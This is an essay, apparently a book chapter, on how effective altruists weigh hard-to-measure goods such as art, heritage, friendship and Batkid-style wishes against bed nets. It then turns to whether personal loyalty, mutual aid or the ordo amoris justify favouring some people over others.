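The usual tool is expected value. A donor multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, and the probabilities can be guesses. Suppose the trustees who are choosing between nets and a ruined concert hall have $1.1 million. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life saved, nets would save 200 children, or 12,000 years of healthy life if each child lived another sixty. The trustees think there is a 30 per cent chance that the restored hall will thrive and receive 2.5 million visits over fifty years, and a 70 per cent chance that it will close after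 250,000. So they expect

0.3 × 2,500,000 + 0.7 × 250,000 = 925,000 visits.

The trustees can compare the two options without measuring the value of a visit. In a break-even analysis, they calculate what a visit would have to be worth for the options to tie, then judge whether that value is plausible. Here it is 12,000 × 365 ÷ 925,000, or about 4.7 days of healthy life per visit. Few visits do that much good, even counting the occasional one that leads a child to take up the cello. If half a day is a generous average, the nets do more than nine times as much good.

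The same method can favour the hall. If the alternative is a safety programme at home that saves a life for every $1 million, the money buys only about 66 years of life, and the hall does more good if a visit is worth more than about forty minutes of life. An effective altruist who reasons this way could think that the hall is a better use of money than much of what rich governments spend on safety.

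Break-even analysis helps when the threshold lies well outside the range of sensible guesses, but when it lies inside that range, the trustees learn only what they disagree about. Funders also use the method for benefits that nobody can observe directly. Coefficient Giving, for instance, has built a tool for estimating how much it would be worth paying to raise the rate of American technological progress by 5 per cent for a year.

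### Gifts that will probably fail

Karnofsky, who later warned about the dangers of maximising, took rough estimates much further in "Hits-based Giving", a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with another that had a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. Both have the same expected value, so he thought a funder should be equally happy with either. The foundation was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the possible success was large enough.

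Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Neither funder had strong evidence that the work would succeed. Karnofsky thought that a funder who demanded such evidence would mostly back ideas that others had already explored and funded. He accepted that he often couldn't put a number on expected value, but he used the concept as a guide to what to look for.

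This approach allows funding for art. Nobody could have run a trial of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* before Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote it, but a funder in 1850 might have guessed that a novel had a small chance of turning many readers against slavery. On Karnofsky's reasoning, that chance could have been enough to justify a grant.

The same reasoning could justify a grant to almost any novelist. Karnofsky picked his examples after they had succeeded, and he acknowledged this might bias the list, though he thought he hadn't drawn them from a very large pool. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post by a reader sympathetic to the idea, proposed a study to count the hits. Counting takes a long time, because even if one grant in ten is a hit, a funder who makes twenty grants has a 12 per cent chance of seeing none. If only one in a hundred is, the chance is 82 per cent. A funder with poor judgement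 could therefore go on for years without anyone being able to tell, which is a good reason to want Karnofsky's other safeguards, such as studying a field deeply and asking how much harm a misguided project could do.

Better odds also don't help when people disagree about what is valuable. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the foundation divides large sums among several sets of assumptions. One focuses on measurable gains for people alive today, and others focus on animals, scientific progress, or preventing global catastrophes. The foundation thinks these views often can't be compared on a common scale, so it gives each a share of the money that depends on how credible it seems. It accepts that this won't maximise good by any single standard.

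The foundation divides its money among several views because it doesn't know which is best, and because the best opportunities within any one of them run out as funding grows. It also gives the case against doing so. An investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that one, and a philanthropist can't go bankrupt by betting on a single view.

A donor who thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that great works matter in themselves could follow this method and spend a twentieth of her giving on them. None of the foundation's four views is about art or personal relationships, though the foundation says the list isn't exhaustive. Dividing money this way is a large concession, because the funder no longer claims that one estimate can rank everything. The method also relies on judging credibility fairly, and a donor who loves opera may overestimate the credibility of the view that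 opera matters in itself.

### Friendship at £85,000 a year

Economists have put prices even on love. Powdthavee (2008), in *Putting a Price Tag on Friends, Relatives, and Neighbours*, used 54,424 responses to a British survey that followed the same people from 1997 to 2003 and asked how satisfied they were with their lives on a scale from 1 to 7. He estimated how satisfaction changed with income and with how often people saw their friends and relatives. In simplified form,

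satisfaction = *a* × income + *b* × time with friends + other factors,

and the price of friendship is *b* ÷ *a*, the extra income that would raise satisfaction by the same amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that seeing friends on most days adds 0.17 points and each extra £1,000 a year adds 0.002. Then seeing friends is worth £85,000 a year, which is the highest value that Powdthavee found.

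The figure is so high largely because actual changes in income buy very little happiness, as *Putting a price tag on friends, relatives, and neighbours* (2008) notes in its abstract. If Powdthavee's estimate of *a*, the effect of income, was half the true value, the price should be halved. People may also see more of their friends because they are already happy. Following the same people over time controls for lasting differences in temperament, but not for a good year that might bring both more parties and more satisfaction. Few people's incomes ever rise by £85,000, so the figure extrapolates from small raises to very large ones.

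First Things' *The “Price” of Happiness* quotes a newspaper report of related estimates, including £304,000 a year for excellent health, £54,000 for marriage and £82,500 for living together unmarried. The magazine objects that some things can't be turned into commodities, but Powdthavee wasn't proposing that anyone sell their friendships. A better objection is that these sums couldn't work as prices, because most people will never have that much money.

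An impartial giver can compare points of satisfaction directly, without converting them into pounds. Suppose that a child saved by a net lives sixty years at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that 0 is no better than being dead. Then $1,000 spent on nets adds about 44 points, each lasting one year. Suppose also that a charity that finds companions for lonely people can raise one person's satisfaction by a whole point for a year at a cost of $500. The same $1,000 then adds 2 points. On these invented but fairly generous figures, friendship is counted, but nets still do 22 times as much good.

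Even an exact figure wouldn't help the mother at the two boats, because her reason to save her son never depended on measurement.

### Paying to mend a church

To value heritage, economists usually ask people what they would pay for it. Nesta's *The Economic Value of Heritage* surveyed visitors to Lincoln, Canterbury, York and Winchester, and the general public, about those cities and their cathedrals. It used contingent valuation, in which respondents state what they would pay to protect a place in a hypothetical situation. In a discrete choice experiment, a less direct method, people choose between packages that differ in features and price, and researchers infer from many such choices what each feature is worth to them.

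Colwill, Milne and Sajeev, in *Willingness to pay for historic churches*, used the second method and found that churchgoers would pay £15.40 to restore a historic church building but only £3.80 to restore a modern one. People who don't regularly worship in a church would also pay more for the historic one. The £11.60 difference is a rough price for whatever churchgoers value in an old building beyond having somewhere to meet. A £5 million repair to a cathedral roof would break even if about 325,000 people each valued it at £15.40.

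The British government's *Applications of non-use values in the context of culture and heritage report* describes several known faults in survey answers of this kind. People say they would pay more than they really would, and the first sum they see influences the one they name. Their answers also depend on whether the payment would be a tax or a donation. The government's researchers tested possible remedies on people who don't visit the Natural History Museum, such as asking them to swear to answer honestly.

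For an effective altruist, the most serious fault in measuring value by what people would pay is that the amount depends on their income. A family living on $2 a day will pay very little for a bed net, though their child matters as much as anyone's. Suppose a churchgoer earns fifty times as much as that family, and the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to income. Then £15.40 means as much to the churchgoer as about 31p does to the family. Comparing the churchgoers' answers with the family's without adjusting for income is therefore not impartial.

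### Batkid

On 15 November 2013, five-year-old Miles Scott, who had been treated for leukaemia since he was a toddler, played Batman for a day. Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants the wishes of seriously ill children, staged crimes across San Francisco for him to foil. Nearly 14,500 volunteers and fans turned out, and the city spent $105,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Batkid saves San Francisco, at a cost of $105,000* (2013).

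The following month Singer wrote a Washington Post opinion piece called *Heartwarming causes are nice, but let’s give to charity with our heads*. He agreed that anyone unmoved by Batkid must be numb. But an average wish cost $7,500, which he thought could save two or three children's lives if spent on nets, or protect 100 from blindness. He added that Miles's own parents would surely have chosen a cure over the day as Batkid. He called his estimate of lives saved conservative, but it looks high now. At GiveWell's current average, $7,500 saves about 1.4 lives. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that should avert about 67,000 deaths, or about 1.8 per $7,500.

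A writer for Philanthropy Daily answered with a story from Christmas Day 1917, when a donor named Anna Peter paid $1,428 to fill a Washington theatre with soldiers about to leave for the war. He was sure that memories of that silly evening later helped wounded men heal. He may be right, but he offers no evidence, and we can't use Singer's numbers to work out how much good the evening did either.

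Other replies are easier to check. According to NHSEB's *Batkid*, a case written for school ethics competitions, readers told Singer that the story had probably inspired hundreds of gifts to Make-A-Wish and other charities. Online donations to the foundation did spike, a spokesman said in East Idaho News' *Batkid’s Make-a-Wish Spikes Donations, Interest in Foundation*, though he gave no amount. The head of the Pittsburgh office said in CBS News' *Batkid's Influence Reaches Beyond Gotham, Sparks Nonprofit Interest Locally* that it had received more volunteer applications in three days than it had in three weeks.

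How much extra giving would it take? The $105,000 would have saved about 19 lives if spent on nets. Let *r* be the good that a dollar of inspired giving does compared with a dollar spent on nets, and let *n* be the share of that giving that is new, meaning that people wouldn't have given it to a similar charity anyway. Leaving aside the fun of the day itself, the event matches the nets if it inspires gifts of at least

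105,000 ÷ (*n* × *r*) dollars.

The value of *n* is probably well below 1. When MacAskill criticised the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 fundraising craze, he reported that people would have donated about half the money his own organisation raised anyway. GiveWell makes a similar correction to its Congo grant, counting only 46 million of the 92 million nets as additional. The last row of the table assumes that each wish does as much good as an extra year of healthy life, shared among the child and the family.

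| Where the inspired gifts go | *r* | Needed if all of it is new | Needed if half of it is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 1 | $105,000 | $210,000 |
| Charities a tenth as cost-effective | 0.1 | $1.05 million | $2.1 million |
| More wishes | 0.012 | $8.6 million | $17.2 million |

So a great deal depends on where people sent their money. If one person in the crowd had been inspired to give $5,000 a year to nets for 21 years, she would have matched the cost by herself. If the gifts all went to Make-A-Wish, as most of the known ones seem to have done, even $8.6 million would come to about $590 for each person who turned out. A famous event can raise that much, as the Ice Bucket Challenge did when it brought the ALS Association $115 million in one summer, but nobody has shown that Batkid did.

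The millions who smiled at the story also gained something. Digiday reported 550,000 tweets and an estimated 1.7 billion impressions (the number of times a tweet may have appeared on a screen). Nineteen lives of sixty years each come to about 600 million minutes, so the event would do as much good as the nets if 60 million people each got a benefit worth ten minutes of healthy life from it. Anyone who accepts this comparison has to believe that many brief pleasures can add up to nineteen children's deaths. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thought they couldn't. In his example, a man is trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a football match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the man should be rescued however many people were watching. Someone who agrees will accept the gifts that Batkid inspired as a defence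 of the event, but not the smiles.

Wishes may also be good for the children's health. *Impact of a Make-A-Wish experience on healthcare utilization* (2018) compares 496 patients at an Ohio hospital who received a wish with 496 similar patients who didn't. Those who received a wish were 2.5 times as likely to have fewer unplanned hospital admissions afterwards, Good Morning America reported. The paper treats a wish as paying for itself if the child's care cost over $10,130 less in the second year than in the first, since that was the average price of a wish in 2016. More of the children who received wishes had savings that large than those who didn't.

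If wishes paid for themselves, Singer's comparison would be somewhat weaker, because a wish would leave society with as much money as before. But the study did not assign wishes at random, and families of children who were recovering may have been more willing to arrange one. Counting the children who met the cost threshold also doesn't show that wishes saved money overall, since a few children with very high costs could outweigh them. According to Big Think, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia, criticised this way of reducing costs to a yes or no. The study's first author sits on Make-A-Wish's medical advisory council. Any savings would go to hospitals and insurers, who are unlikely to spend them on bed nets.

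### What seeing goodness does

Defenders of inspiration need evidence that it changes what people do. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave the name "elevation" to the feeling of witnessing great kindness or courage. People often describe it as warmth in the chest and a wish to be better.

In 2010 Simone Schnall, Jean Roper and Daniel Fessler showed some students a television clip in which musicians thanked the mentors who had helped them. Others saw a comedy or a nature film. The experimenter then asked for help with some tedious problems and told the students they could stop whenever they liked. Those who had seen the musicians worked about twice as long as the other two groups. The comedy group's result suggests that being cheerful isn't enough. Julie Van de Vyver and Dominic Abrams later found that an uplifting video made people give more to charity, while one that outraged them made them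 more willing to take political action.

All this helping happened soon after participants watched the clip. The best-known study with a longer follow-up is by Keith Cox, who surveyed students after a spring-break volunteering trip. Those who had felt more elevation on the trip did more volunteering of the same kind three months later. But Cox couldn't assign the feeling at random, and students who already cared more about the work may have both felt more and done more. The experiments show that elevation can cause brief helping, but there is little evidence that it causes the years of giving that the Batkid calculation depends on.

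Individual testimony suggests that emotionally powerful work sometimes helps keep people in effective altruism. In *Emphasizing emotional altruism in effective altruism*, a 2022 post on the movement's forum, a member argues that awe and outrage should have a larger place in it. He needed essays like "500 Million, But Not a Single More", about the eradication of smallpox, to fully grasp the movement's ideas, and thinks that he and others might not have stayed without them. He suggests more fiction, films and graphic novels. A $20,000 film that persuaded one viewer to give $5,000 a year for bed nets for thirty years would raise $150,000. This is a strong argument for funding such films, but it applies only to art that leads people to support effective charities, which is very little of the art in museums.

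### Numbers nobody measured

Critics can accept all this and still distrust the results. Foltin argues that relying on measures like the QALY neglects dignity, community and the chance of systemic progress, and makes ideological choices look like objective calculations. Adding a rough guess about dignity may not fix this, because trustees are likely to ignore a colleague's guess when it appears next to an estimate based on twenty trials.

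They may even be right to do so. Karnofsky argued on GiveWell's blog in 2011 that donors shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally, because an estimate that is both very high and very rough is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery. Suppose that charities typically differ from an ordinary one by a factor of about three. A trial finds that charity A is 20 times as good as the ordinary one, give or take a factor of 1.6. Someone guesses that charity B, which paints murals, is 100 times as good, give or take a factor of ten. In powers of ten, the spread among charities is 0.5, the trial's error is 0.2 and the guess's error is 1. The weight that each estimate deserves is

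0.5² ÷ (0.5² + error²),

which is 0.86 for A and 0.2 for B. After multiplying the powers of ten by these weights, A comes out about 13 times as good as the ordinary charity and B about 2.5 times. The murals had the higher estimate and are still the worse bet.

This is a good defence against the charge of prejudice, since the preference for measured benefits follows from treating error consistently. But if the spread of 0.5 comes from charities that researchers found easy to study, it may be a poor guide to murals. A charity with a rough estimate also gets little money, so nobody pays for the study that would improve the estimate. Donors who want to count everything should therefore spend some money on studying the murals.

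More research won't help with effects that nobody can foresee. The philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. This seems like a good act, but the woman turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Any act that changes who meets whom will eventually change who is born, so most of its consequences are hidden from the person who acts. The philosopher Hilary Greaves replies that random effects like these shouldn't trouble us, because we have no more reason to expect them from one choice than from the other. She is more worried about effects that we have some reason to expect but can't weigh up, such as how saving children affects population and economic growth.

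Critics sometimes cite the unknown long-run effects of buying nets as a reason to prefer the concert hall, but the hall's long-run effects are at least as hard to guess. The objection instead threatens the claim to have compared total consequences. A donor who buys nets can still say that a child's survival is a large and likely good, but she can no longer say that she knows the world will be better on balance.

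### The opera that is also best for the poor

If people may count every benefit, they can usually find enough to defend what they already wanted to do. Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in the movement, described this in a 2016 forum post about what he called suspicious convergence. He imagines a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his friend says she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that giving to the opera turns out to be best for that too.

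The opera might do some good for welfare, but it's very unlikely to do the most. If there are a thousand possible gifts and the two goals are unrelated, the chance that the same gift is best for both is one in a thousand. The chance is higher if gifts that serve one goal tend to serve the other, but the best gift for one will still usually be good, not best, for the other. So someone who says his favourite gift is also best by a new standard has probably been looking for reasons to justify it.

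Lewis meant this to apply to effective altruists as much as to their critics. He doubted effective altruists who first chose global health for its immediate benefits and later concluded that it was also the best way to improve the distant future. Similar doubts arose in 2022, when a charity at the centre of the movement bought Wytham Abbey, an old manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million as a conference venue. Supporters argued that retreats there would help people do important work. They may have been right, but the people making that estimate would also be staying in the house. The charity later put it up for sale.

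The warning doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and sometimes two goals do converge. A donor can test herself by asking whether she would accept the same argument from someone whose tastes she doesn't share. A defender of Batkid who counts the gifts it inspired should be willing to count gifts inspired by a football club or a televangelist.

### Whether anything is ruled out

A theory that can count fairness, friendship, novels and the smiles of strangers may seem to exclude nothing. Singer came close to accepting this in the Boston Review in 2015, when he replied to critics, several of whom thought effective altruists neglected political reform. He answered that evidence for a better strategy couldn't refute the movement, because "effective altruists will then adopt that strategy". The journalist Larissa MacFarquhar worried that telling people not to give to research on the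 disease that killed someone close to them would crush the roots of their morality. Singer replied that if it did, effective altruists would have to change their tactics, perhaps by encouraging a bereaved parent to give a little to leukaemia research and more to children in poor countries.

Michael Nielsen calls this move "EA judo", because each criticism of what the movement does ends up strengthening it. On this account, a critic who shows that land reform does more good than bed nets has done effective altruism. This can be very frustrating, and it sometimes judges the movement too leniently. If its members repeatedly overlook a kind of good, their methods or habits are at fault, and being willing in principle to change their minds is a poor excuse for not having done so.

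But Singer's answer has content, because people can check many of the estimates made in pursuit of doing the most good. Evidence can't refute the aim itself, any more than it could refute a doctor's aim of curing patients, but it can show that an estimate is wrong. If Make-A-Wish published what it received in the months after Batkid, and where else its new donors gave, readers could use the table above to settle much of the argument.

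The charge does succeed against anyone who adjusts the estimates freely. If a donor raises her guess about the value of opera each time bed nets look better, her theory rules nothing out. To avoid this, she could write down her estimate of the value of an evening at the opera before she sees the price of saving a life.

An effective altruist's impartial aim excludes reasons of personal loyalty, however generously she counts hard-to-measure goods. When a woman supports a hospice out of loyalty because her mother died there, impartial reasoning can count that loyalty only as a fact about what will keep her giving.

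## Whether love for people justifies favouring causes, neighbours and nations

A woman who supports the hospice where her mother died may say that her loyalty is itself a reason to do so, whether or not it leads her to give more. Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that she could put her mother first while her mother was alive. But the hospice now cares for other people, so she has to explain why her reason to care for her mother is also a reason to favour them. People who favour their neighbours, their old school or their country have to explain something similar.

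### A gift in memory of a fiancé

Theron Pummer, who thinks that people who give should give effectively, discusses a case like hers in Practical Ethics' *People and charitable causes are importantly different things*, a post on an Oxford philosophy blog. He starts with a kindly alien who lands on Earth, finds $3 million in a briefcase and knows nobody. The alien cares about everyone equally, and so gives nearly all the money to the most cost-effective charities. People who already live here have lovers and friends, and Pummer grants that a woman may save her fiancé from one lake while ten strangers drown in another. Then the fiancé dies of cancer, and she decides to give a good part of her income to a cancer charity. Pummer's argument against her choice runs roughly like this:

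1. Her love for her fiancé may justify putting his life ahead of strangers' lives.
2. The cancer charity can't help him now. The people it helps are strangers to her, and so are the people a malaria charity helps.
3. So her love for him doesn't justify putting cancer patients ahead of malaria patients.
4. If the same gift would prevent either one death from cancer or a hundred from malaria, she should prevent the hundred.

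Pummer accepts that she has some reason to give to the cancer charity. He only denies that her loss makes the reason stronger.

She could reply that she is giving to honour her fiancé. Pummer answers that the fiancé belonged to many groups, including people with cancer, people with crippling illnesses and people who suffer. If relieving suffering honours him, she can relieve far more of it by giving to a malaria charity, and she can explain the connection to any friends who don't see it.

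This is the weakest part of Pummer's argument, because people honour the dead by picking out what was particular about them. A gravestone that read "A person who suffered" would be accurate but would hardly commemorate anyone. The couple spent his last months on a cancer ward, and a gift to research on his disease is connected to those months in a way that a gift of bed nets isn't. If he had been a doctor in Malawi, nets might honour him better. Another reader of the post suggested that bereaved people wish they could have saved the person, and try to redeem themselves by helping someone else with the same illness. That may well be why many of them give, though most have nothing to redeem themselves for.

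So a gift can honour a particular life, and the choice of cause can be part of that. But the honour doesn't grow with the amount. If the woman gave $500 to a cancer institute with a letter about her fiancé, she would honour him about as well as if she gave $50,000, and the other $49,500 would save nine lives at GiveWell's average cost per life. If he had asked her to give the whole sum to research and she had promised to, though, she would have a special obligation to do it, and that obligation wouldn't depend on causes being like people.

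The philosopher Roger Crisp found the post persuasive but worried about the effect of saying such things in public. Most donors give because of some personal connection, and if they come to think it gives them no reason, they may stop giving altogether. Crisp quoted Bernard Williams, who expected Singer's methods of persuasion to produce "a defensive and resentful contraction of concern". Pummer replied that it might be worth it even if nine readers in ten gave up and only one switched to malaria. If the malaria charity does *m* times as much good per dollar, and a share *s* of the donors switch while the rest stop, the total rises as long as

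*s* × *m* > 1.

If *m* is 100, more than one donor in a hundred has to switch. This doesn't account for any donors who feel insulted and become less generous in other ways too.

### The child on the doorstep

Donors sometimes have a personal connection to the person asking for money. In *Being right on the money*, Greaves describes a neighbour's child who knocks on her door and asks her to sponsor a swim for Save the Children. She could do more good by giving the £5 to one of the most cost-effective charities, but she thinks it would be churlish to say so, or even to think it. Greaves adds that other connections can also draw people to particular causes. A traveller may have talked with people in a refugee camp and seen what they lack, and a woman who has experienced sexism may want to support charities for women and girls.

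Greaves notices that effective altruists tend to be relaxed about how much people give but strict about where they give it. This makes sense as marketing, since changing charities is usually a small sacrifice for the donor and can matter far more than giving extra. But she finds it hard to justify on principle, much as Brian Berkey did in the case of gifts to a hospice. If a personal prerogative lets people keep most of their income, it should also let Greaves give the child £5, because turning the child away would be a sacrifice for her too.

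Scheffler's rule, which lets people decline to do what is best unless the loss to others is more than *M* times their own, gives some idea of how far this permission extends. For £5, a donor can buy about one net, which gives the children who might use it an expected 24 days of healthy life. If *M* is 1,000, and we ignore whatever good Save the Children would do with the money, Greaves may sponsor the child as long as refusing would be at least as bad for her as losing about 35 minutes of healthy life. An awkward year with a neighbour could easily be that bad. A woman who gives $5,500 in memory of her fiancé forgoes saving one expected life of sixty years, so not giving would have to be at least as bad for her as losing about three weeks, which is also believable. At $55,000, the figure is seven months. A memorial doesn't mean ten times as much when the cheque is ten times as large, so the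 rule is more likely to permit small memorial gifts than large ones.

Greaves insists that the donor must have a good personal reason, not a whim. Someone who wants to help cancer patients should still want each pound to help them as much as it can. A donor who gave £1,000 to one cancer charity and learned that £100 would have done more for similar patients at another would feel like a fool. Greaves likens comparing charities to getting two or three quotes before paying a builder.

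### Which relationships need favouring

The prerogative protects anything that a person would find hard to give up, including a sailing boat, so it doesn't show that a relationship matters more than a hobby. *Four steps for toning down partiality*, a blog post addressed to Christians, proposes a test specific to relationships, which allows partiality only where the relationship is valuable in itself and needs partiality to thrive. The post counts close family, close friends and a local church as likely to pass, but doubts that people who merely live nearby or share a nationality do. It also recommends keeping partiality cheap, for instance by meeting a friend for a picnic instead of a restaurant lunch.

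Being on good terms with the people next door has some value, and it might not survive if Greaves turned their child away every year, but it would survive if she gave £5 rather than £500. The woman's relationship with her fiancé, by contrast, mattered as much as any could, and she would be failing in it if she never thought of him again. But she can remember and mourn him without favouring cancer patients, so on this test the memorial is a good way of loving him, but love doesn't require it.

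Many partialists would find the test too strict. They would think a father owed his daughter some help with her college fees even if their bond might survive his refusal to pay any of them. If Simon Keller is right that a mother's reason to help her son is the son himself, she doesn't need to ask what the relationship requires. The test is more useful for weaker ties, where the tie is almost the only reason people can give for their partiality.

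### Neighbours who help one another

In *Solidarity Over Charity*, Pearlman argues that effective altruists are too quick to limit partiality to the family. She defends mutual aid, in which people in one area exchange money, goods, favours and care without dividing into donors and recipients. For example, a well-off old man may need someone to collect his prescription, and a working-class member may lend a truck to a middle-class woman who is moving house.

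Pearlman's main example is a man called John, whom you meet on the way to a café. He has only a thin blanket, it is 10 degrees Fahrenheit (about −12°C), and the winter shelter doesn't open until 8.30 pm. You could spend $8 on a hot drink and a sandwich for him or send the $8 abroad to treat about nine children for parasitic worms. She thinks that buying the sandwich is both permissible and good, and that taking out a phone to donate the money instead would insult John. She also cites the philosopher Frances Kamm's point that only a handful of people see John that day, while anyone can give to the deworming charity at any time.

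Buying him the sandwich also creates what Pearlman calls relationship goods, such as solidarity, care and the beginnings of a community. She thinks these have intrinsic value, and that a utilitarian who values them only for their results makes the same mistake as a friend who values you only for what you can provide. She is arguing only against utilitarians who think people do wrong whenever they do less good than they could. She doesn't object to someone giving a tenth of their income to effective charities and also joining a mutual aid group.

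John's case is a poor illustration of relationship goods, because you have only just met him. The reasons for helping him are much like the reasons for saving the child in the pond. Kamm's point is also weaker than it looks, since the children stay untreated if everyone who could give leaves it to someone else. A better illustration is a woman in Pearlman's network who wrote that she hadn't had her hair done since her teenage daughter died of cancer the year before, and asked if anyone would come to her house to do it. Several people offered. A donor couldn't have bought her this from another continent, and the network depends on its members caring more about one another than about everybody else. So mutual aid passes the test, even though favouring neighbours in general may not.

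It passes mostly as a way to spend time. Someone could cut the woman's hair on Saturday and still send a tenth of their own salary abroad. Where the group needs money, it faces the problem that effective altruists begin from, which is deciding what to do with too little of it. It has had to limit requests for petrol cards and stop taking requests for rent because it couldn't meet the demand. Pearlman openly acknowledges this, and that some organisers burn out. A network can also share only what its members have, so the parents in a poor village may look after one another devotedly and still be unable to pay for nets.

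### Dues for the concert hall

A person might also support local institutions because she uses them. In *Charity as a conflationary alliance term*, Jan Kulveit argues that people use the word "charity" for several activities with different purposes. Some gifts pay for shared goods that the giver enjoys. Kulveit pays dues to a national climbing association that maintains routes anyone may climb, and gets more from the routes than the dues cost. Music lovers who support their local concert hall do much the same. Other gifts support a group the giver belongs to, as when graduates give to their old university and share in its prestige. Kulveit uses "impartial philanthropy" only for gifts meant to benefit others regardless of any connection.

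Suppose a concert hall needs $500,000 a year on top of its ticket sales, and each of 1,000 regular listeners would value another year of concerts at $800. If they all give $500, each is better off by $300. But any one of them could keep the $500 and still hear the music as long as the others paid, and if enough of them did this the hall would close. Kulveit thinks the best version of the complaint against effective altruists is that a music lover who gives only to bed nets, because they do more good than the hall, defects from an arrangement that benefits her. He compares this with deciding each time whether a lie would do more good, a habit that does harm even if some of the decisions are right.

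This is a good reason for listeners to pay their share, and effective altruists can easily accept it, because the payment comes from money they keep for their own lives. It doesn't give people who never go to concerts a reason to pay, and it can't justify one listener giving millions. Dues also shouldn't count towards a tenth that someone has pledged for helping others. Kulveit warns against telling people that such gifts aren't real charity, partly because he thinks most people's concern for strangers grew out of concern for their own group. He also prefers donations to taxes, since concert-goers tend to be better educated and a tax might move money from the poor to the elite. But if donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, other taxpayers still pay part of the bill.

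One of Kulveit's readers saw no sign that effective altruism had made people less willing to fund climbing clubs or halls. The complaint is still worth taking seriously in principle, because people make it about whole societies. A commenter on the Practical Ethics post illustrated it with a simple model. Communities X and Y have *n* members each. Each member divides an amount *Q* of moral concern equally among the people in their own community, so everyone gives and receives *Q*. A, who belongs to X, then divides hers equally among both communities, so each of her neighbours gets *Q*/2*n* from her instead of *Q*/*n*. The commenter thought the neighbours could fairly feel short-changed, and suspected that feelings like this lay behind populist resentment of cosmopolitan elites in Europe.

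If everybody in both communities did what A does, though, each person would receive

*n* × *Q*/2*n* + *n* × *Q*/2*n* = *Q*,

exactly as much as before. A's neighbours lose only because nobody in Y returns the favour. If Y is a malarial district and the concern takes the form of money, the people there can't. The commenter's complaint therefore depends on the idea that people who can't repay have a weaker claim to help, and few people would apply that idea to a child in a pond.

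### The order of love

In January 2025 J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, appealed to an order of this kind on Fox News to defend his government's immigration policy. ChurchLeaders' *Was What Vance Told Hannity About Immigration Actually a ‘Christian Concept’?* quotes him as saying that "your compassion belongs first to your fellow citizens", though he added that this didn't mean hating foreigners. He described an old Christian idea that you love your family, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and can turn to the rest of the world after that. When Rory Stewart, a former British minister, objected, Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love", and asked whether Stewart really thought he owed a distant stranger what he owed his own children. Hardly anyone thinks so, but the policy Vance was defending concerned fellow citizens rather than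 children.

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa around 400, says in *On Christian Doctrine* that people should love everyone equally but, since nobody can help everyone, should pay special regard to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought closest. He imagines someone with a thing to give away that only one person can have. If two people come whose need and relationship to him are equal, he can do nothing fairer than draw lots. Augustine thinks closeness settles whom to help in a similar way, "by a sort of lot". This gives closeness a modest role, because a lottery is a fair way to choose between equal claims, but people don't usually draw lots when one person is starving and the other is not.

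In the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, Thomas Aquinas gives closeness more weight. He rejects as unreasonable the view that Christians should feel the same love for everybody and favour those near them only in their actions, because he thinks feelings should match the actions they lead to. He distinguishes the good we wish people, which may be greater for those who are holier, from the intensity of our love, which is greater for those who are closer. He also holds that relatives come first in matters of nature, such as providing the necessities of life; fellow citizens come first in civic matters, and fellow soldiers on the battlefield.

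In the article *Whether we ought to do good to those…*, Aquinas turns from loving to helping. He compares a generous person to a fire, which gives most heat to whatever is nearest, and says that, other things being equal, we should help those closest to us first. But he adds that a person should sometimes help a stranger in extreme necessity before his own father, if the father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and another is in greater need, he says "it is not possible to decide, by any general rule", whom to help, so a prudent person has to judge.

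Vance is right that Aquinas thought people should love some neighbours more than others. But Vance described something close to a queue, with foreigners last, whereas Aquinas weighed closeness against need, so a stranger in urgent need can come before one's own father. The difference matters for foreign aid because the needs of fellow citizens never run out, and a country that met them all first would never help anyone else. A child with severe malaria is in extreme necessity and a daughter who wants a more expensive college is not, so Aquinas gives the father with $11,000 some reason to buy the nets. But Aquinas was probably thinking of strangers whom a person meets, and did not have to consider a donor who could find someone in extreme necessity on any day. If such a donor treated every case as an exception, little would remain of Aquinas's order of love.

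Pope Francis wrote to the American bishops in February 2025 that people discover the true order of love by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan. The Catholic theologian Stephen Pope made the longer scholarly case in *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris* (2026). He keeps the idea that love has an order, and thinks each Christian has to work out a responsible one from their own history, abilities and place in society. He reads the idea in the light of modern Catholic teaching on solidarity and the principle that the goods of the world are meant for everyone. He concludes that any truly Christian order today has to give high priority to the needs of the very poorest, at home and abroad. Catholic Moral Theology's *Parochial Altruism vs. Boundary-Crossing Love*, one of a series of responses, praised his account and agreed that the tradition has consistently asked for special care for people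 whom others ignore.

Those who reject Catholic teaching on the world's goods needn't accept Pope's conclusion, but Vance had appealed to that tradition. Pope's view also differs from effective altruism. The poorest people are sometimes very expensive to help because they live far from roads or in war zones. An effective altruist would often help others instead, because the same money would do more good, but Pope thinks Christians have a reason to help the poorest anyway.

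### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, which sounds like a short version of Vance's argument. The dispute was mainly about AI. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), several leading figures in the AI industry had just called for slower development because of the risk of catastrophe, and the administration feared falling behind China. President Trump called the danger a hoax. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused groups linked to the movement of pressing for regulation that would make the country less competitive.

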